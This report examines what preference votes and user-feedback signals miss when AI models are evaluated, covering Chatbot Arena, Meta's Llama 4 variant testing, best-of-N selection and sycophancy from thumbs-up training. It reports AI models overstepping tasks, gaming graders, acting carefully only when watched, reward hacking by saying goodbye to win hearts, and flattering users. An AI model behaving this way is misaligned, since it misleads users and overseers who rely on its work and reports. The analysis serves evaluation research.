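### Long tasks and delayed harm

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by opening files, running programs or sending messages. A vote on one written answer is weak evidence of how a model will behave thirty steps into such a task. For example, an agent may finish the job but also delete a folder it was not asked to change.

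Arena ranks agents separately, partly by whether they complete their tasks, and the results differ from those on the text leaderboard. In the rankings for 16–22 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first among agents by a wide margin but seventh on text.

Extended use can also reveal habits that a short test misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants. According to Mowshowitz, it often goes beyond its assignment and is good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, even when that work isn't what the user meant. Most of the user feedback Mowshowitz saw was negative. In the same month, Arena's voters ranked the model fifth for building web pages. One commentator's impression of user feedback is weak evidence, but it doesn't necessarily conflict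 with the Arena ranking, since a model can build an excellent web page and still be tiresome to supervise for hours.

Some harm appears only after the vote. A tenant may prefer a confident letter and learn three months later that the claim it recommended was filed in the wrong court. By then the vote has already counted in the model's favor. Attackers may likewise find a security hole in a program a year later, or a diet plan may take months to make someone ill. In each case the user may have judged the answer sensibly given what they knew then.

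### People who don't vote and conduct nobody sees

Other harm falls on people who took no part in the battle. If a model helps a tenant post fake reviews, the landlord loses business and future renters read false complaints, but only the tenant votes.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their work measures helpfulness and overlooks safety, and they see a need to evaluate safety separately. In their data, an automatic filter flagged 3% of user requests as unsafe. The person who makes such a request also votes on the responses, and may well prefer the model that complied. A model could then get a low score for a refusal that most other people would have wanted.

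Votes provide even less information about how a model behaves when nobody is checking its work. A model that is careful only when a person will read the result would win as often as one that is always careful, because a person reads every result in a battle. But the two could behave very differently at a company that leaves a model to process invoices overnight and checks only the total in the morning.

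## Private variants, Llama 4 and publishing the best score

An Arena score applies to the version of a model that people voted on, and a developer can release a different one. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the score of a version that nobody could download. Within weeks, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants (unreleased versions under aliases) on Chatbot Arena before the launch. The paper started a dispute with Arena about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing only the best score.

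### What Meta submitted

Maverick was one of two Llama 4 models that Meta released for anyone to download. The launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Llama 4*, praised Maverick's performance for its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

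Meta disclosed that this version was experimental by listing it on the leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But nothing there indicated that the result didn't apply to the Maverick that readers could download. Meta's announcement added to the confusion by using the experimental version's score to promote the downloadable one.

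On 8 April, Arena released more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. That version's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). People who tried the downloadable version noticed that it wrote much more plainly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference".

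Arena then added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews. A post on X from 11 April, quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put it in 32nd place.

Meta said that it had optimized the experimental version for "conversationality" and that it often tries out different versions of its models. Neither practice is unusual, but the explanation confirms that the second-place version was tuned for the kind of chat in which people vote.

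Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the *Financial Times* as he left the company that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had picked a different model for each benchmark to improve its scores, as reported in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun may not have been a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and criticized much of Meta's AI operation in the same interview, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But his account fits what the two rankings had already shown.

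Even if Arena requires developers to release the same version they tested, a developer can still raise its score by testing many versions instead of one and releasing the one that scores highest.

### Why the best of many scores is high

Testing N versions and publishing only the highest-scoring one is called best-of-N selection. It raises the published score even if all the versions are identical. If a developer submits the same model under ten aliases, each copy gets different voters and prompts, so the ten scores will differ by luck, and the highest will probably be above the model's true strength.

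If the scores follow a bell curve, a simple formula gives the expected result:

expected best score = mean + c × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, and c depends only on the number of versions. *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives c as 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.00 for 27. For 50 versions, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest scores as 4.498 times the spread. Half of that distance lies above the mean, so c is about 2.25.

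The value of c grows slowly with the number of versions, so going from 10 versions to 50 adds less to the expected best score than going from two to 10. The spread usually matters more, and it has two sources.

The versions' scores differ partly because of luck in the voting, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues calculate the standard deviation due to luck as about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 points for 3,000. The scores also differ because of true differences between the versions, which remain however many people vote. The total spread is the square root of the sum of the two squared spreads, so a true spread of 20 points and a luck spread of 6.3 give √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points.

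The table shows the formula's results for different numbers of versions. The true spread of 20 points in the last column is an assumption, and Singh and colleagues use the same figure as an example.

| Versions tested | c | Gain if identical, 1,000 votes each | Gain if identical, 3,000 votes each | Gain if true spread is 20 points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
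| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 12 | 39 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 42 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 47 |

Fresh votes after the release gradually remove the gain from luck. Suppose a developer tests 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each and publishes the best, which scores 14 points too high. The next 3,000 voters will, on average, rate the model at its true strength. Even if Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, the score is then only 7 points too high, and after 27,000 fresh votes the error is down to about 1.4 points. If the winning version really is 40 points better than the average one, that lead will remain as fresh votes come in.

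Less noisy measurement also leaves less luck to exploit. When AI models judge answers in place of people, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied this idea to Chatbot Arena data and found that designs that averaged over such choices reduced the possible range of gaming by roughly 43%.

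### Counting the private variants

Arena doesn't publish a list of private variants, so Singh and colleagues had to find them. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to open about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. The script asked both models who they were and who had trained them, then posed a trivial question and voted for a tie. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the ranking.

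The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 in the section for questions about images. The researchers couldn't identify the developers of 14 more.

These counts rely on models identifying their own developer, which they sometimes get wrong. The three months also included the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta's total may be unusually high. But the script recorded only a small sample of battles and could have missed some variants.

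*The Leaderboard Illusion* didn't establish that Meta chose the highest-scoring of its 27 variants, because the researchers could not see the private scores. The peer-reviewed version reports only that one developer tested 27 variants before publishing a model in second place. Meta may have tested some of them for other reasons, such as comparing model sizes. But it was able to choose by score, and LeCun's remark makes it more likely that it did.

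The researchers also noted how quickly the lead changed in November 2024. A Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Google model took it back the next day. Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week, so it was probably testing several at once.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the paper's researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which develops its own chat models. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear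 in too few battles.

Arena's rules may have allowed all developers to test private variants without some of them knowing it. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs. In its reply, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing wording left some doubt.

### Two experiments with Cohere's models

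Singh and colleagues submitted Cohere models to Arena in March 2025 to measure the benefit of extra entries. They entered one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different aliases without telling Arena that the two were identical. They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, which did well on different benchmarks.

The table shows the results. The margins on the gaps are approximate and combine the intervals that the researchers published for each score.

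| Models | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | 95% margin on the gap | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, entered twice | 1,069 | 1,052 | 17 | ±30 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,097 | 1,059 | 38 | ±34 | 9 |

Arena correctly objected that the identical models' scores differ by no more than ordinary noise, since their intervals overlap. (It gave the lower score as 1,054.) With intervals this wide, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and by more than 17 about a quarter of the time.

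Singh and colleagues showed that a developer who enters two copies of a model can publish the one that scores higher by chance. In a crowded part of the ranking, 17 points were enough to pass four other models. Arena could correctly reply that the advantage would fade with fresh votes.

The objection is weaker for the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which LMArena did not discuss. Their intervals also overlap, but the 38-point gap is slightly larger than the margin of error on the difference, so voters probably did prefer one of them. If this gap were typical, the spread among such variants would be about 34 points, including luck. But one pair is far too little evidence that it is typical, and the researchers chose these two because they had different strengths.

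### Eleven points or fifty

The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for the gain from testing many variants. The figure is about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix.

The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because the best of 20 scores is on average higher than the best of 10. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points, and with that spread 10 variants would gain about 41. In its reply, Arena disputes a claimed boost of "100+ points", so the 100-point figure is probably left over from the first version, and the 50-point figure is the one to use.

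Arena's more basic objection, in its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, was that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve around 1,200 points, so the gain depended entirely on the spread the researchers chose. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real Chatbot Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues answered part of this objection. Their revised simulation generates individual battles and estimates the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does. But they still assume a value for the variants' true spread, and the size of the gain depends on that assumption.

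The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone raises the best score. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points. Their approximation puts c at 2.8. The more accurate value of 2.25 lowers the gain to 14 points, close to Arena's figure of 11. If the variants' true scores have a spread of 20 points, their appendix puts the gain at about 56 points, or 47 with the more accurate value.

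Most of the difference between 11 points and about 50 therefore comes from whether the variants differ in substance. Arena argues in its note that the simulation confuses choosing a better variant with luck in measuring it. Arena considers only the luck a bias, and writes that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

### How much variants differ

Llama 4 is the clearest evidence that variants can differ widely. One version of Maverick ranked second and another about 32nd, though their names differed only by a label. Luck cannot explain a gap that large, and the published battles showed that the experimental version had a distinct style.

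Voters also notice differences between successive versions of a model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.8 million Arena votes with the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 times for other models from the same lab.

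The researchers' explanation is that two near-copies agree on most things, so a voter's choice depends on the few details that differ. Suppose two versions write almost the same letter to a landlord, but one always adds a list of documents to enclose. A voter who likes the list will choose that version nearly every time. Against an unrelated model, the list would be only one of many differences, and some of the others might favor that model.

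This supports Singh and colleagues' assumption that variants differ by more than noise, but it doesn't show how large the true spread is. Developers usually release a new version because they have changed something, whereas some private variants may differ only slightly. The effect also barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

Testing another variant adds less chance of a lucky score if it is similar to those already tested, because similar variants tend to get the same questions right on a test with fixed questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants could have been tested before a published lead lost statistical support. In the scenarios they considered, 27 correlated variants raised the lead needed for statistical support by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

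An outsider doesn't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each level of similarity, the largest number of variants at which a lead would still hold up. In one of their examples, if the correlation between every pair of variants was at least 0.56, a lead would hold up for as many as 17 variants but not for 27.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their answers to fixed questions. Of 394 leads by one model over the next, 391 were too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. One of the other three was no longer convincing if the developer had tested three or more versions. So the test could not separate most neighboring models, whether or not developers had hidden variants.

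Chatbot Arena gives similar variants more independent chances at a high score than a fixed test does, because each variant gets its own prompts and voters. Two identical copies of a model would score the same on a fixed test if they always gave the same answers, but the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart on Chatbot Arena.

### Choosing what voters like

If voters truly prefer one of a developer's variants, its higher score is accurate. In the example with 50 variants and a true spread of 20 points, the developer gains 47 points by publishing the best score. About 43 of those points reflect voters' real preference, and about 4 come from luck.

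Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain from testing several variants and publishing the best score as bias. In one of their simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing more variants. This is unfair to a rival that could submit only one entry or didn't know it could submit more. But a buyer gets the developer's published model, not its average one, so the comparison is misleading only to the extent that the published model's score was due to luck.

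Arena goes further and considers the extra selection useful. The Decoder reported that the company called it "a positive thing" if early testing and data help developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer. Whether this helps a particular buyer depends on what else changes when a developer chooses a variant by votes.

Another formula gives the expected effect on any other trait, provided that the trait and the score are related roughly in a straight line:

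expected change in the trait = c × correlation between trait and score × spread of the trait

In an invented example, a developer has 27 model variants, and the share of letters in which a variant gives a tenant the wrong deadline has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the variants. Variants that state deadlines more confidently win more votes but are also wrong more often, so the error rate has a correlation of 0.3 with the score. Publishing the highest-scoring variant instead of a random one then raises the expected error rate by 2.00 × 0.3 × 2, or 1.2 percentage points.

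The same choice would lower the error rate on deadlines by 1.2 points if the correlation were −0.3, and would make no difference on average if there were no correlation. Outsiders can't measure these correlations for private variants, because they see neither the losing models nor their scores.

Arena also argues in its reply that any sizable boost in score "has to come from substantial model improvements". But "improvements" here can include a style that voters like. Voters liked the experimental Maverick's long, cheerful answers, so by their standard it was better than the version Meta released, but it fell in the ranking when Arena corrected for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting. A law firm that wanted plain summaries might well have preferred the released version.

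Singh and colleagues explain that developers typically end up with several candidate models of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks. If one has a clear lead on Chatbot Arena, that can be the reason they release it over the others.

A developer can also build a new set of variants from the winner and test those. The gains from each round then add up, along with any side effects. Yang and Chen exclude this case from their guarantee, which covers only a set of variants the developer fixed before seeing any test feedback.

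### Who gets the data

Taking part in Chatbot Arena also gives developers data. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, Arena has to send every prompt there, so the developer sees all of them even if Arena shares nothing else. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, also let Arena give developers a sample of up to 20% of the votes from a private test.

More variants bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%, according to Singh and colleagues.

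The researchers used the number of battles each developer's models had appeared in to estimate its share of all the data. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but which have restrictive licenses, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open-source licenses received 8.9%.

Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their true share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Arena's figure includes open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers' two categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Even so, two companies received slightly more data than all 124 open models combined.

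Part of the imbalance comes from how often each model appears. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of the sampled battles, compared with about 3% for a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. These figures are maximums from daily samples of only 100 to 200 battles, so picking the highest value inflates them too, especially for a company with 25 models, which has many more chances of a lucky day than one with three. Luck alone could not explain the gap between 3% and 34%, however. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that the largest labs tend to have several of the best models.

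Arena also retires old models, which then stop receiving new prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They included 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

### Training on Arena prompts

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, but a developer with last month's prompts can predict some of next month's because users repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January.

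To find out how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version was trained for the same length, but examples from Chatbot Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. An AI judge, GPT-4o, compared each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

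| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, hence the paper's claim of a 112% gain. Most of the increase came with the first 30% of Arena data.

Arena replied that ArenaHard does not represent Chatbot Arena because it is a fixed test scored by an AI judge rather than by human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But that correlation comes from models with a wide range of abilities, and may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. If the AI judge gave higher scores for something in the Arena examples that human voters care less about, the model would gain more on ArenaHard than on Chatbot Arena.

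Raising a model's win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% would add about 205 points on the Arena scale. A leading model is unlikely to gain that much from Arena data, because the experiment started with a small model that had seen none in this round of training, and leading developers already have plenty of conversations to learn from. Singh and colleagues still think they underestimated the benefit, because they tried only three mixtures, did not tune the training, and had much less Arena data than the largest labs.

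The researchers interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had overfitted, meaning that it had adapted to Chatbot Arena without becoming better in general. The evidence for this is incomplete, because MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and practice at answering users' requests would not necessarily improve that. The model may have become better at helping people with common requests, which would be a real improvement for many buyers. A test with human judges and prompts from a different chat service would help to distinguish these explanations.

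### Arena's rules in autumn 2026

Arena has since tightened the rule that mattered most in the Llama 4 episode. To get a leaderboard score before a model's official release, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and commit publicly to releasing it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the model again. Under this rule, Meta could not have kept the experimental Maverick's score while releasing another version.

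The rules Arena published on 30 April 2026 also let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. These instructions can change the length and tone of answers without altering the model itself. A copy of the rules from late October no longer includes this permission.

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes after its release. This addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised to keep such a label until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current rule applies regardless of how many models the developer tested, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

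Retired models now appear on a public list, as Arena had promised. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include a private variant.

Singh and colleagues' most important proposals are not part of the rules. They wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three. The October policy sets no fixed limit, and a developer can withdraw a private variant before its test is complete. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score whatever the result.

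In its *FAQ*, Arena argues that private testing lets users influence which models developers release. It says companies already test many variants privately, and Chatbot Arena opens that process to everyone. Voters take part in the choice but don't learn its outcome. Only a variant that the developer decides to release can receive a public score, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many others it beat.

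## Thumbs-up feedback in training and release decisions

A company with its own chat product can also use its customers' reactions to train and test models. It can train a reward model on the reactions and use that model to change how the next version answers. It can also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version while the rest keep the old one, and compare the two groups' reactions when deciding whether to release the new version.

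Developers seldom describe in detail how they use thumbs-up feedback in training or release decisions. Meta has published two accounts with figures, and OpenAI explained its methods after a ChatGPT update went wrong in April 2025.

### From a button to a reward model

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how they trained a model to receive more of these reactions.

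They chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would stay. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. These are only associations, and people who give hearts on their first day may already like chatbots more.

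Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. To have enough examples of hearts to learn from, the team built a dataset of a million answers in which 10% had one. Each entry contained the answer, the user's latest message, up to ten turns of the earlier conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. The team then trained a small Llama 3 model on this data as a reward model, called P[Love], which estimates how likely an answer is to get a heart.

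A label of 0 doesn't mean that the user disliked the answer. A tenant who copies an excellent letter and closes the app produces the same label as one who finds the letter useless. P[Love] therefore predicts which answers people will react to, and usefulness is only one reason for reacting. Answers that received hearts included facts that users took to be correct, but also encouraging messages and friendly goodbyes.

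Hearts and thumbs-ups also don't compare two answers directly, as a battle does. To measure how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it as a winner or loser. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on the pairs, so the missing comparison seems to be a minor problem. But crowdworkers had judged every answer in that dataset, so the experiment didn't test what happens when some users give no feedback.

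P[Love] predicted hearts well. It ranked a randomly chosen answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time, and its scores depended little on answer length. However, it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly.

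### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues then trained a larger Llama 3 model using P[Love] and two other reward models, one that predicted which answers expert annotators would find helpful and one that penalized unsafe answers. They made three versions of the chat model that differed only in the weight on P[Love], and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

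| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" | Unsafe answers in a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% | 11.4% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% | 12.7% |

The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version got 28% more. Hearts are so rare that even a million prompts leave considerable uncertainty. The 95% intervals are about 1% to 19% for the moderate version's gain and 19% to 37% for the aggressive version's. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true intervals are probably wider.

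Both trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often add a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The chat model learned to say goodbye more often, even when the user didn't want to leave. In one example, a user typed gibberish and the aggressive version said goodbye, and it said goodbye again each time the user typed something else. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

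The increase in goodbyes is an example of Goodhart's law. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but about 60% of the increase in goodbyes had already appeared in the moderate one. Someone reading a sample of conversations could easily miss the change, because most goodbyes are appropriate.

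The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell noticeably. The paper puts the drop at 16%, a percentage that means little because this type of score has no natural zero. If the scores are read as Bradley–Terry strengths, the gap of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts that the baseline's answer would be preferred about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%, a much smaller loss.

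P[Love] also helped predict the results of A/B tests. Across ten earlier models that had not been trained to get hearts, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, though even 0.80 is strong. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of facts and safety. They warn that the score alone would mostly measure a positive tone.

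The published results don't show whether people who got the more cheerful versions came back more often. Hearts were correlated with return visits among users of an ordinary model, but that link could weaken once a model has learned to get hearts by saying goodbye.

### Four biases in user reactions

A different team at Meta decided against using reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model that powers AI characters people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

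The team trained separate reward models to predict five user reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. It found four biases in these models, which it calls user-signal models.

One bias comes from delayed feedback. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter about a deposit, and the model first replies with a question about which country the apartment is in. The tenant will probably give the thumbs-up to the finished letter rather than the question, even though the question made the letter correct. A model trained on such ratings learns to skip the question and write a long answer immediately.

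People also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, compliments and good wishes are common, so the reward model credits these pleasantries. Nie and colleagues consider this the same problem that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It also closely resembles the problem with goodbyes in the other Meta study.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies with the type of conversation, for example between romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model can therefore predict many reactions correctly from the type of conversation alone.

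The last bias comes from earlier messages in the conversation. A user who has been happy for ten messages will probably like the eleventh, so the reward model gives too much weight to the user's earlier mood and too little to the latest answer.

The biases from topic and mood should matter less when a developer compares several answers to the same message, because the answers share a topic and history. But a reward model that has learned mainly to recognize topics may then be little help in choosing between them. The biases toward pleasantries and against clarifying questions remain, because answers to the same message can differ in both.

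Nie and colleagues therefore used trained annotators as their main source of preferences. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only as additional scores for choosing which sample answers to train on. The annotators' preferences also needed cleaning, so the team filtered out pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis.

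Correcting the reward model doesn't remove every bias. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, but the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps, probably because the chat model copies the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### How an A/B test measures engagement

Nie and colleagues ran an A/B test for every model update, typically comparing 10% of traffic on the new version with another 10% on the current version over a week.

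They measured engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose 50 people send 40 messages a week each and another 50 send 4, for an average of 22. If a new model annoys 25 of the lighter users so much that they leave, the average among the remaining users rises to 28, although nobody likes the new model better. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both measures.

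Random assignment makes an A/B test much stronger evidence than a comparison of user numbers between rival products. In such tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The tests measured how much people used the characters over a week, not whether the conversations were good for them.

Version 12 was the exception. In its A/B test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Before a release, the team used a reward model to compare the new version's answers with the previous version's. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12's answers better in 70.7% of cases, well above the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. The figure was only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers.

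The reward model behind these percentages predicted annotators' preferences rather than thumbs-ups, so thumbs-ups didn't cause the failure. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 toward unusual answers, for which the reward model's scores were unreliable. The model that predicted thumbs-ups probably wouldn't have helped, because its scores also rose between versions 7 and 12.

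Version 12 used many emojis, and the team later reduced them. But emoji use had also risen sharply in version 11, and that version raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone are unlikely to explain the failure.

The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning, because a very large predicted improvement may mean that the model is exploiting a weakness in the reward model. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again.

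In this case, an A/B test exposed a problem that the reward model had missed. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 did not.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and users' choices had already played a large part in its training. ChatGPT showed users two answers and recorded which one they preferred, millions of times a day, according to extracts from a *Wall Street Journal* report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement in internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o, and engineers kept relying on the method, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

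OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including ones to memory, the freshness of the training data and the use of feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from ChatGPT users.

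The engineers made many versions, chose a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI also reported that the A/B results looked good, as did most of its tests on prepared prompts.

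Staff who tried the model by hand were less enthusiastic. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found its behavior slightly off, but that their concerns were more about tone and style and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with the account by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

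OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers could offer only their impressions, while quantitative data supported launching. OpenAI decided to release the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one person jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

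Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account published on 2 May, it said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up reward probably amplified the shift.

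OpenAI calls this an "early assessment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the company's internal review had a simpler finding, that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The two explanations are compatible, since a new reward matters more when the others have less influence. But neither account includes an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so we can't tell from them how much of the sycophancy that reward caused. Ratings may not have been the main source, because Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in the small models they studied was there before preference training.

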